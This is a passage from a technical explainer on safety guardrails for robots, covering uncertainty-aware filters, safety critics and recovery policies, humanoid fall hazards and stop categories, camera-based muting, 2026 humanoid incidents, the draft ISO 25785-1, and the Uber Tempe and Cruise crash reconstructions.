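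UNISafe trains several small networks to predict the next latent state, and their predictions disagree where there was little training data. It separates this disagreement from the ordinary randomness of the scene and uses conformal prediction to set a threshold for it. The filter treats anything above the threshold as a failure, just like a fallen block, and steers away from it in advance.

The team tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions.

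| Filter | Failures | Unfinished tasks | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe without separating out randomness | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failures but overrode more than a third of the steps. Without the separation (last row), the filter also avoided situations that were merely noisy, and the robot left over a quarter of its tasks unfinished.

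The conformal threshold limits only how often UNISafe flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar. Seo and colleagues point out that the world model can also be wrong in familiar situations, where UNISafe would not raise an alarm.

### Can a monitor fail together with its policy?

SAFE takes its input from the policy it monitors, and a latent filter often shares a world model with the robot's planner. Kim and colleagues want guardrails to avoid such sharing, and Mootz and colleagues tested its downsides. In their simulated maze, a planner pushes a ball past a block toward a goal. The block is visible in the camera image but can't be inferred from the ball's position and speed. The team built three filters and calibrated each to let through 2 percent of hazards.

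| Features the filter uses | All hazards let through | Hazards caused by the block let through | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| The planner's network, trained with safety labels added | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Those of a separate network trained only on safety labels | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The planner's features had lost the information about the block. Its network learns to predict its own next features, and it can do that well without encoding an obstacle. The team then made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The filter using the planner's features classified both scenes the same way in every pair, rejecting both in 484 pairs and accepting both in 116. More training on those features could not fix this, because they no longer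 contained the information needed to tell the scenes apart.

All three filters met the overall target, within sampling error. Most hazards in the maze came from walls, so the average could meet the target despite a 15 percent miss rate for the block. A conformal guarantee for hazards in general can therefore hold even when a filter does badly on one kind. Calibrating on block hazards alone would expose the problem, but a filter that can't detect the block could then meet the target only by refusing even more often.

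Sharing features also made the robot less useful. The ball reached 39 percent of the reachable goals when the filter used the planner's features and 72 percent when it used the separate network, the same share as with no filter. With the separate network, however, the ball touched the walls in 6 percent of runs, compared with at most 1 percent for the other two filters. These results come from one small simulated maze, and a VLA's features may well retain more of the scene.

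The logic still applies to SAFE, which can detect failures that show up in the VLA's features, such as a trembling arm. But if the features leave out a wine glass, SAFE can't respond to the glass either, which Or calls a silent failure. Neither paper tests a VLA in this way, though it would be easy for researchers to photograph the same table with the glass in two places and compare the scores. A separate network can recover what the policy's features omit, provided the camera captured it.

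### A safety critic that uses measured distances

A monitor can work without using the policy's features. Chen and Nan (2026) describe one in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Its inputs are the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle and the speed of approach, though the exact inputs vary by task. The monitor is a safety critic, a network that estimates how dangerous a proposed action is, and it leaves the policy unchanged. One output estimates the risk of a collision, and the other adds up danger that builds before contact. The training data include deliberate collisions, because a competent policy rarely collides.

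If the robot is moving away from the obstacle, the guardrail allows its action. At moderate risk, the guardrail searches for a similar action and uses it only if doing so lowers the estimated collision risk by a set amount. When the robot is very close to the obstacle and the risk is high, a recovery policy takes over.

In a simulated task where an arm carries an object over a wall, the share of runs with a collision fell from 94 to 13 percent with the guardrail. Task success rose from 90 to 95 percent because the arm got stuck against the wall less often. In a large maze, the collision rate fell only from 65 to 41 percent. In a third task, reaching past an obstacle, it fell from 70 percent to zero, but this result needs checking. The thesis counts any distance below 20 mm as a collision, yet it gives an average smallest distance of 13.2 mm for the runs with the guardrail, so the two figures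 can't come from the same measurement.

In the wall task, adding the small corrections to recovery raised the number of collision-free runs from 108 to 130 out of 150. An older method that only switches to a recovery policy collided in 6 percent of runs but never finished the task. With a higher threshold, it finished the task in 92 percent of runs but collided in 97 percent.

Chen and Nan also identify a problem for any monitor that keeps learning during deployment. When the guardrail prevents a collision, the new data record a dangerous situation in which no collision occurred. After enough such examples, the critic may learn that the situation is harmless and stop intervening. They keep mixing older recordings of real collisions into the training data, which should help.

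Recalibrating a conformal threshold can raise the false-alarm rate if every alarm ends the run. Nobody finds out which of the stopped runs would have succeeded, so the only successes on record are the ones that stayed below the threshold. A new threshold based on those successes will be lower. With a 5 percent target, the true false-alarm rate would rise to about 10 percent after one recalibration and 14 percent after two. Operators therefore need some supervised runs in which the system records alarms without acting on them.

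### What should follow an alarm

SAFE's alarm ends the run or hands control to a person. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026) criticizes guardrails that only refuse. A car heading for an obstacle at 10 m/s will hit it if the controller refuses to steer.

The ReGuard guardrail learns the alarm and the escape manoeuvre together. It uses the same kind of value function as the latent spill filter, but its input is a written description of the scene, because the experiment uses language models to steer a simulated car, which moves at constant speed between obstacles.

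The team compared ReGuard with a monitor trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. Used alone, this monitor had the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it raised an alarm. The car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. The researchers then added a recovery policy that reached the goal in 82 percent of runs when it did all the steering. This hardly helped, because the alarm came too late for the car to turn. The car reached its goal more often with ReGuard than with any of these combinations.

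An alarm is early enough only if the fallback still has time to work, so an engineer can't choose the threshold without knowing the fallback. This is the strongest argument in the paper, and it also applies to robot arms. Conformal prediction on successful runs doesn't account for the fallback.

ReGuard is far from reliable. When it steered entirely by itself, it crashed in 18.8 percent of runs, compared with 13.2 percent for a version with exact information about the scene. It also approved 44 percent of the actions after which its own escape manoeuvre failed to save the car. Training needs a simulator that shows realistic consequences, which is hard to build for spills and soft objects.

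Calling a person for help works as a fallback only if the person acts on the call. In another test, Pandya and colleagues limited ReGuard to giving written advice to a simulated driver. The crash rate fell from 55 to 25 percent with an ordinary driver, but only from 68 to 57 percent with one that ignored advice unless it seemed urgent. ReGuard received the correct steering direction in both cases, so the difference came from how the driver responded.

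Some robots can't always stop safely. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts whether a humanoid could return safely to a neutral standing position. That movement can be risky if people are close by, the floor is slippery or the robot is holding something. With early warning, an operator can move the robot to a place where it can still stop safely.

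## Humanoid robots that cannot simply be switched off

Cutting the power is the standard fallback for a fixed robot arm. Brakes lock the joints, and the arm can't topple because its base is bolted to the floor. A two-legged robot, however, stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If a safety system cuts power to those motors, the robot can fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

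ISO uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The term also covers four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels.

### How hard a humanoid falls

Some humanoids weigh almost 200 pounds, or about 90 kg, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. Digit 5, the newest model from the US company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*.

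The energy released in a fall depends on the robot's mass m, gravity g and the distance h that its centre of mass drops:

E = m·g·h

If Digit 5's centre of mass is at half its height, a fall flat onto the floor releases 129 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.905 m ≈ 1,145 joules. A 22.7 kg load, the most the robot is built to lift repeatedly, adds about 245 joules if held 1.1 m above the floor.

A robot that tips over like a stiff pole hits a standing person before it has dropped that far. Digit 5 hits a person 0.8 m away when it is leaning by 26 degrees and its centre of mass has dropped by only 9 cm. The table gives the energy at first contact for Digit 5 and for a 90 kg robot 1.80 m tall.

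| Position of the person | 90 kg robot | Digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standing 0.8 m away | 83 J | 118 J |
| Kneeling 0.8 m away, with their head 1 m above the floor | 174 J | 251 J |
| Lying on the floor | Up to 795 J | Up to 1,145 J |

Only part of this energy goes into the person's body, but the smallest value in the table is about 160 times what the contact limits for factory arms allow a hand to absorb in a brief impact (about half a joule). After the impact, the robot's weight can press on the person with up to 1,265 N, compared with a limit of 140 N for a clamped hand.

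A real robot with limp joints would fold at the knees and hips and land closer to its feet than a stiff pole would, in a direction that nobody controls. The stiff-pole estimate is still useful for deciding how far away people should stay. Digit 5 can reach 2.2 m high, so with its arms raised it could hit someone about 2.2 m away. The formula for separation distance around factory arms has no term for a machine that topples after it has stopped.

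### How Digit's emergency stop changed

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company ran into this problem. The third-generation Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new hazard because the robot fell if it had trouble communicating with the controller.

Agility later put a safety controller inside the robot, on a small industrial computer separate from the main one, that can intervene if the main software has a bug or makes a bad decision. Agility also added a category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that the motors stay powered while the machine slows down and lose power only afterwards. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. Digit can now make a controlled stop when it loses communication.

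A category 1 stop doesn't help if the battery dies or a knee motor fails, because the robot needs both, as well as working balance software, to stop gently. Agility doesn't explain which computer keeps Digit upright during the stop. If the main computer does this, the safety controller can trigger a stop but depends on the computer it supervises to carry it out.

Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people, so every Digit it has deployed works behind physical barriers, which limit how many robots a customer can use. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, rules out putting "10-by-20" plexiglass walls around each of 150 warehouse robots. If those dimensions are in feet, the enclosures alone would take up about 2,800 square metres.

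### What Digit 5 does when someone comes close

Agility, which unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026, aims for what it calls cooperative safety, in which robots and people share a space without barriers but stay a safe distance apart. That is less demanding than collaborative safety. Melonee Wise, then Agility's product chief, explained in Tech Briefs that collaborative safety applies when a person and a robot can touch the same part at the same time.

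Digit 5 detects people using AI algorithms and sensors. Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, says only that the sensors are vision-based and of several types, while Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı* lists cameras and depth sensors. The robot uses lights and sounds to announce its next movement. A separate safety controller triggers the protective response if someone comes too close.

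Digit 5's response to a person depends on how far away they are. It can go around someone who is still some way off, or stand still to let them pass. If they keep coming, it can slow down, stop, sit down or switch off its motors. In TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Velagapudi contrasts this with a robot that shuts off abruptly and then needs a restart.

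A robot that sits stably can lose power without toppling, so sitting solves much of the fallback problem. But sitting down takes time, and Agility doesn't appear to have published how long. If Digit 5 needed 0.3 seconds to react and 2 seconds to sit, a person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s would cover 3.7 m before it was seated. To be seated before the person came within 1.81 m, its own height, the robot would have to start reacting when they were 5.5 m away. Anyone within 5.5 m in either direction along an aisle could then make the robot sit down, and it would get little work done in a busy warehouse.

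Agility therefore has a reason to let the robot stand still first and sit only when someone is very close. This may be an acceptable compromise, because a powered robot that stands still rarely falls. But people then spend time within range of a standing 129 kg machine, which makes a large movement when they are closest. Nobody outside the company can judge the compromise without figures for how often Digit 5 loses its balance while standing or sitting down.

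The account of Digit 5's protection comes almost entirely from Agility, which has not released detection rates or trigger distances. Agility claimed in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that it had already solved cooperative safety. Velagapudi was more cautious after the launch, saying that Agility was still building its safety case, the documented argument that a machine is safe, and that the robot's computer was part of it. Early access for customers is due in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year.

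### Why 65,000 hours behind barriers prove little

Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customer sites. Those hours are evidence that Digit can carry bins day after day, and they gave Agility experience with worn parts and software faults. But the barriers kept people out of range, so the hours include almost no cases of a person near the robot, which Digit 5 has to handle. Digit 5 also has new legs and a new system for detecting people.

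Even 65,000 hours of robots working beside people would be a small sample. If nobody had been hurt in that time, engineers could be 95 percent confident only that injuries happen less than once in about 21,700 hours. A fleet of 500 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would work that many hours in just over two days.

The number of falls during those hours would be much more informative, because a fall behind plexiglass has the same mechanical causes as one in an open aisle. Agility doesn't appear to have published that number.

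Rare faults in the safety system also occur more often across a large fleet. The heise article *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the safety controller in the earlier Digit offers functions at performance level d, which allows between one dangerous failure in 10 million hours and one in a million. The fleet of 500 would run for 3.65 million hours a year, so at those rates each safety function would fail dangerously somewhere in the fleet between once in about three years and nearly four times a year. Such a failure injures someone only if the function is needed before anyone discovers the fault, which is much more likely when the robot works beside people than when it works behind a barrier.

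Demonstrations are even weaker evidence. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, points out that a polished demo shows what a robot can do under ideal conditions but not how it behaves in rare, ambiguous situations.

### NVIDIA Halos and cameras around the site

Digit 5's person detection runs on hardware from the chip maker NVIDIA, which launched Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026. Halos is a set of hardware and software for building robot safety systems. Dotson (2026), in *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*, names Agility as the first company to use it.

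The hardware is IGX Thor, a computer powerful enough to run large AI models. It includes a safety processor, called the safety island, with its own power, clock and connections. The safety island is physically isolated from the processors that run the AI, so it should be able to send a stop signal even if they freeze. NVIDIA describes it as capable of SIL 3, the second-highest of four grades in a general standard for safety electronics. This means that engineers can use it in a system of that grade, but not every robot containing it reaches the grade.

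The software layer, Halos Core, is an operating system that collects hardware errors and passes them to the safety island. One version also divides the computer into two isolated virtual machines, one for AI programs and one for safety-critical programs, so a crash on the AI side should leave the safety programs running.

Halos also includes a design for using fixed cameras around a site, which NVIDIA calls outside-in safety. It works in four steps:

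1. An AI program tracks people and vehicles in the camera images and turns their movements into events, such as "a person has entered the loading area".
2. A monitor looks for blocked cameras, lost connections, faulty images and distribution shift, for example when the lights dim.
3. Another program combines the events from several cameras, passes on those with high confidence and discards those that arrive too late.
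4. A decision program on the safety island stops the robot, changes its speed or temporarily mutes its onboard safety functions.

Fixed cameras could be especially useful for humanoids. A camera above an aisle can detect someone behind a shelf long before the robot's own sensors can, which gives the robot time to sit down. Agility is also working with FORT Robotics, a maker of safety controls, on systems that give Digit information from beyond its own sensors. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that the partnership includes a handheld pendant that lets a manager stop a robot.

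### When cameras switch a safety function off

Muting is the riskiest of these uses. NVIDIA's example is a driverless forklift that loads trailers. Its own sensors can misidentify the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so it moves very slowly or stops. When the cameras show that the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is in the loading area, the decision program mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. If a worker then enters the area, the program switches the system back on.

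Suppose workers enter the area 1,000 times while the forklift is in the trailer. The forklift's own system and the cameras each miss 1 percent of those entries, independently of each other.

| Arrangement | Workers missed |
|---|---|
| Onboard system alone | 10 |
| Cameras can also stop the forklift | 0.1 |
| Cameras only mute the onboard system and switch it back on | About 20 |

In the last arrangement, the worker is protected only if both systems work. The same cameras can therefore make a site a hundred times safer or half as safe, depending on how the integrator uses them. Cameras that mute the onboard system have to be far more reliable than cameras that only add another way to stop the robot.

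NVIDIA claims that its approach gives higher throughput and more reliable safety coverage than onboard sensors alone, but its announcement contains no rates of missed people or needless stops. NVIDIA says the inspection company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for trailer loading. It also cites 18,000 engineering years of work on vehicle safety, which probably helped with the chip and the operating system but isn't evidence that the cameras detect a worker in a dark loading bay.

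### A blocked camera or a late message

If steam obscures a camera or a light goes out, the monitor raises an alert, and the decision program switches the robot's onboard safety functions back on until conditions recover. This is a sensible fallback because the robot can still protect people without the cameras. Agility's old external controller was more dangerous, since the robot fell when it lost the connection.

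Discarding late messages prevents the system from acting on old information, but a discarded message may be the one that reports a person. Suppose a worker enters the loading area and the program discards the event because it arrives two seconds late. A muted forklift moving at 2 m/s has travelled 4 m by then, and it will keep going unless something else ends the muting.

The monitor also checks for lost connections, so a complete network failure should restore the onboard functions. A short delay affecting one camera is more likely to go unnoticed. An integrator can make the permission to mute expire unless fresh messages renew it, for example every 0.2 seconds, so that a late message ends the muting. NVIDIA lets integrators customise the check for late events and doesn't specify a time limit in its announcement, so the protection depends partly on each site's settings.

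### Collapsing on the spot and doing without legs

The German company Neura Robotics makes 4NE1, a two-legged robot weighing about 80 kg. According to the company's founder, David Reger, the robot first tries to recover its balance when it detects a problem, such as a knee joint that stops responding. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building.

A controlled collapse makes the danger zone much smaller. If the robot comes down within half a metre of its feet, someone standing a metre away is safe, while a robot that falls like a pole could hit them. A controlled collapse doesn't protect a technician kneeling at the robot's feet. It also requires enough working joints, and a falling robot may have lost some of them. The Wall Street Journal report includes Reger's description but no test results.

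Other makers avoid legs. Dexmate puts its robots' batteries and electronics in a wheeled base, which keeps the centre of mass low. Dexmate's co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the robot "will not fall". That is nearly true on a level floor, but lifting heavy loads makes a wheeled robot less stable. If the wheels are 0.3 m from the centre line and the combined centre of mass is 0.4 m high, the robot tips when it brakes harder than about 7.4 m/s². If a load on long raised arms moves the centre of mass up to 0.9 m, the limit falls to 3.3 m/s². Unlike a legged humanoid, the robot would still stay upright if someone cut its power while it was standing still.

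For work on flat floors, a wheeled base is therefore the simpler way to protect people. Legs are worth their extra risk mainly on steps or rough ground, or where a wheeled base doesn't fit.

### Incidents at shows and restaurants in 2026

The best-known humanoid incidents of 2026 happened in public places and involved kicks and flailing arms. In March, a dancing robot at a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, struck a table and scattered chopsticks and condiments. The company said that a guest had asked for the robot to come closer to the table and that the limited space affected its movement, according to Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying*.

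The dance was preprogrammed, and Haidilao denied that the robot had malfunctioned. If that is right, the robot performed its routine correctly in the wrong place. A simple safety constraint would have prevented the incident by letting the robot start dancing only if nothing was within reach of its arms.

Staff also had trouble stopping the robot. HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc* reports that three employees had to pull it away by a strap. It cites the technology analyst Joanna Stern, who said the robot should have an emergency stop but the staff didn't seem to know how to use it. Jacobs's *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* describes an employee holding the robot with one hand while apparently searching for the controls in a phone app. Nobody was injured.

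In a case reported in June, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports that the boy was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained about the staff's slow reaction. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". The public accounts don't establish whether the robot had any way to detect the boy, but a fence around the stage would have protected him either way.

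A month earlier, a robot tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang and then kicked at the performers around it. NDTV blames confusion caused by the crowd but gives no evidence. In August, a humanoid thrashed about on the floor at the World Robot Conference in Beijing (RIA Novosti, *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"*, 2026). The cause isn't publicly known.

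People can safely switch off a humanoid robot only when it is already lying on the floor, because it can't fall any further. A designer could add a rule that cuts the motors whenever the torso has been tilted by more than 60 degrees for half a second. The robot would then need an operator's permission to stand up again. This rule would probably have ended both incidents within a second.

Agility argues that companies whose robots hit people at demonstrations have not made safety a priority. Agility competes with these companies, but its criticism is fair in the Cupertino case, where no distance check or stop button that staff could use prevented the accident.

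In June 2026, humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of nobody who had been seriously hurt or killed by one of their robots. That offers some reassurance, but it isn't an injury rate, and the number of robots is rising fast. China alone made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, and an official expects more than 100,000 for the full year. China's industry ministry has proposed a mandatory ethics standard that would give every humanoid a tamper-proof identifier. These identifiers could help investigators link incidents to particular robots if someone also kept a record of the incidents.

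### ISO 25785-1 is still a draft

No published ISO standard is written for industrial robots that have to balance. According to a proposal for one, as summarised by the British standards body BSI, the standard for driverless trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill this gap. In ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, names falls after a loss of power as one of the new hazards the standard has to address. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and hope to publish it around May 2028. The group wants to define safety outcomes and leave the technical solution to manufacturers, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics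 Are Being Built* (2026). Under that approach, a robot could be allowed to sit down, collapse in place or step out of the way, if its manufacturer can show that doing so protects people.

In September 2026 the text was still a committee draft under review. Once the committee agrees on it, ISO's member countries vote on the next version, which needs approval from at least 75 percent of those voting (ISO, 2026). A final vote follows.

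If both schedules hold, Digit 5 will go on general sale several months before the standard exists, and early customers will have it up to a year before that. They will have to rely on older standards, Agility's safety case and outside certifiers. Agility and NVIDIA are helping to write ISO 25785-1. Their practical experience is useful to the committee, but they also have a commercial interest in requirements their own products can meet.

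The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not apply to the restaurant in Cupertino, the show in Xinjiang or any home. For robots in such places, ISO refers to other standards such as ISO 13482. A second part, on integrating the robots into a workplace, will follow.

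## Two self-driving crashes in which the protective layer failed

Public accounts of the restaurant and stage incidents don't cover what the robots' software was doing at the time. Two crashes of self-driving cars are far better documented. These cars are also robots, and they have guardrails that should slow them, stop them or call on a person. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car from the robotaxi company Cruise hit a pedestrian, stopped, then drove on with her underneath.

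The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the Tempe crash from the car's own records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned on the San Francisco crash, one by a law firm on Cruise's dealings with regulators and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes. Parts of the technical report are blacked out. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combines the two reports into one timeline and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

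Neither investigation found a broken part that could explain the crash. Exponent (2026), in an article on applying lessons from cars to other robots, calls this kind of problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that the system behaves as intended but falls short in some situations. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers such problems.

### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

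The Uber car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph (20 m/s) on a lit road at night. An employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from left to right, where there was no crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away, and full braking would have stopped the car in 2.1 seconds.

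| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
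| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |

The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" and treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It also had no goal for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It therefore planned, 1.5 seconds before impact, to pass the woman on the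 right, the side she was walking toward.

She covered roughly 9 m in those 5.6 seconds. A straight line through two of her positions a second apart would have led into the car's lane.

Engineers could have found this fault without driving, by replaying recorded trips, randomly changing the objects' labels but not their positions, and checking whether the predicted paths jumped. The software should keep an object's past positions even when its label changes. Uber adopted this rule after the crash and also made the software consider that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. This is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other situations, because Uber already knew which crash it had to prevent.

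Uber hadn't fixed the problem even though its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks.

An indoor robot could also keep relabeling someone who is pushing a laundry cart or carrying a large box. But a slow robot can manage without labels, because at 1.2 m/s it can treat every nearby object as a person who might walk toward it and still get some work done. A car doing this at 20 m/s would have to brake for almost everyone near the road, so it depends much more on predicting where people will go.

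### One second without braking

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second, a step called action suppression. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay to avoid violent manoeuvres for hazards that didn't exist.

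Needless hard braking can be dangerous on a road. Uber's self-driving test cars had been involved in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these 25 followed hard braking.

The rule for what the car did after the one-second delay made the delay much worse. The car would brake hard only if braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. But the delay began only when braking within those limits could not prevent it, and in Tempe the car travelled nearly 19 m closer while it waited. The car could therefore brake hard only if the hazard had moved away or the software had misjudged it. If someone really was in the way, the car would sound an alert and slow gently.

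Removing the delay alone would not have reduced the impact speed much. When the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to roughly 17 mph. But Uber limited how fast braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have hit the woman at over 30 mph. Uber later raised the limit to 20 m/s² per second, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 22 mph. These rough estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

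The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module had no rule for handling commands from both systems at once.

Volvo simulated the crash with its system switched on and varied the woman's walking speed and direction. The car braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of 20 variations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling very close to 43 mph, the system's upper speed limit for pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. The factory system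 would therefore probably have prevented the collision or made it much less severe.

After the crash, Uber moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's braking command should take priority. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time.

Two design rules follow. Stopping-distance calculations have to count any waiting time as reaction time, so a guardrail that needs to verify a hazard should brake while it does so. A working guardrail should also stay on until its replacement has passed the same tests. Running the Thatcham test with Uber's system driving would have exposed both problems. A test that counted needless stops but not missed hazards would have made the delay look like an improvement.

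The delay matters at least as much for a slow robot. In one second, the warehouse robot from the stopping-distance example travels 1.2 m, more than twice its braking distance of 0.45 m. The Volvo travelled 19 m in one second, slightly less than its full braking distance. Waiting is also less justified indoors, because a needless stop rarely causes a rear-end crash. Combining two guardrails is easier too, because a stop command can override everything else. But designers can still repeat Uber's mistake, for example by letting cameras mute a forklift's onboard safety system.

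### San Francisco: a stop that lasted a twentieth of a second

The Cruise car had nobody on board. A pedestrian crossed its lane against a red signal and then paused in the next lane, where a Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The table combines Koopman's timeline with the technical analysis that Cruise released.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
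|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands 6.6 m in front of the Cruise car, which is travelling at 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off again |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
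| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The analysis concludes that the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that, in view of the car's cameras. The software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would enter the car's path, but not whether they might hit each other. Koopman argues that a car should treat a collision in the next lane as a danger to itself. Such collisions are rare, so braking for them would cause few needless stops.

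The worst mistake came after the impact, when the software pulled the car over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. To work out where the car had been hit, the software used the positions it had tracked just before contact. The woman was so close that the car's own body hid most of her from the laser scanners. Only a raised leg, bent toward the next lane, was in view, so the software registered a side impact.

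The car was already in that lane, so it should have stayed there. But its map misplaced the edge of the lane, so the software treated the stopping place as unacceptable. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph (3.4 m/s). It stopped because of the wheel-speed mismatch, without recognising that someone was underneath. Without that mismatch, it might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

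### When the fallback causes the harm

Engineers call the result of such a pullover a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the term suggests too much safety, because it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Moving out of traffic is often sensible, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets. But this pullover would have been safe only if the software had correctly judged the kind of collision and the woman's position, and it misjudged both.

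Under Koopman's rule, a car must not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is certain, including anyone underneath the car. He also wants the car to wait briefly for remote assistance. Engineers can write the rule as a permission that lets the car move only if it has located everyone it was tracking before the impact. Cruise's software first detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact and last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before it. After the impact, the software had no reliable position for her, so the rule would have kept the car still.

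To test a fallback, engineers could place a dummy low in front of the bumper, where the scanners can't detect it, and trigger the collision response. They should also feed the software a wrong collision type and a wrong lane edge, and check that the car still stays stopped.

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. According to the law firm's report, the chief executive and chief operating officer decided against it, and the chief executive called the crash an "edge case". California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, on 24 October, partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging, as Cruise acknowledges.

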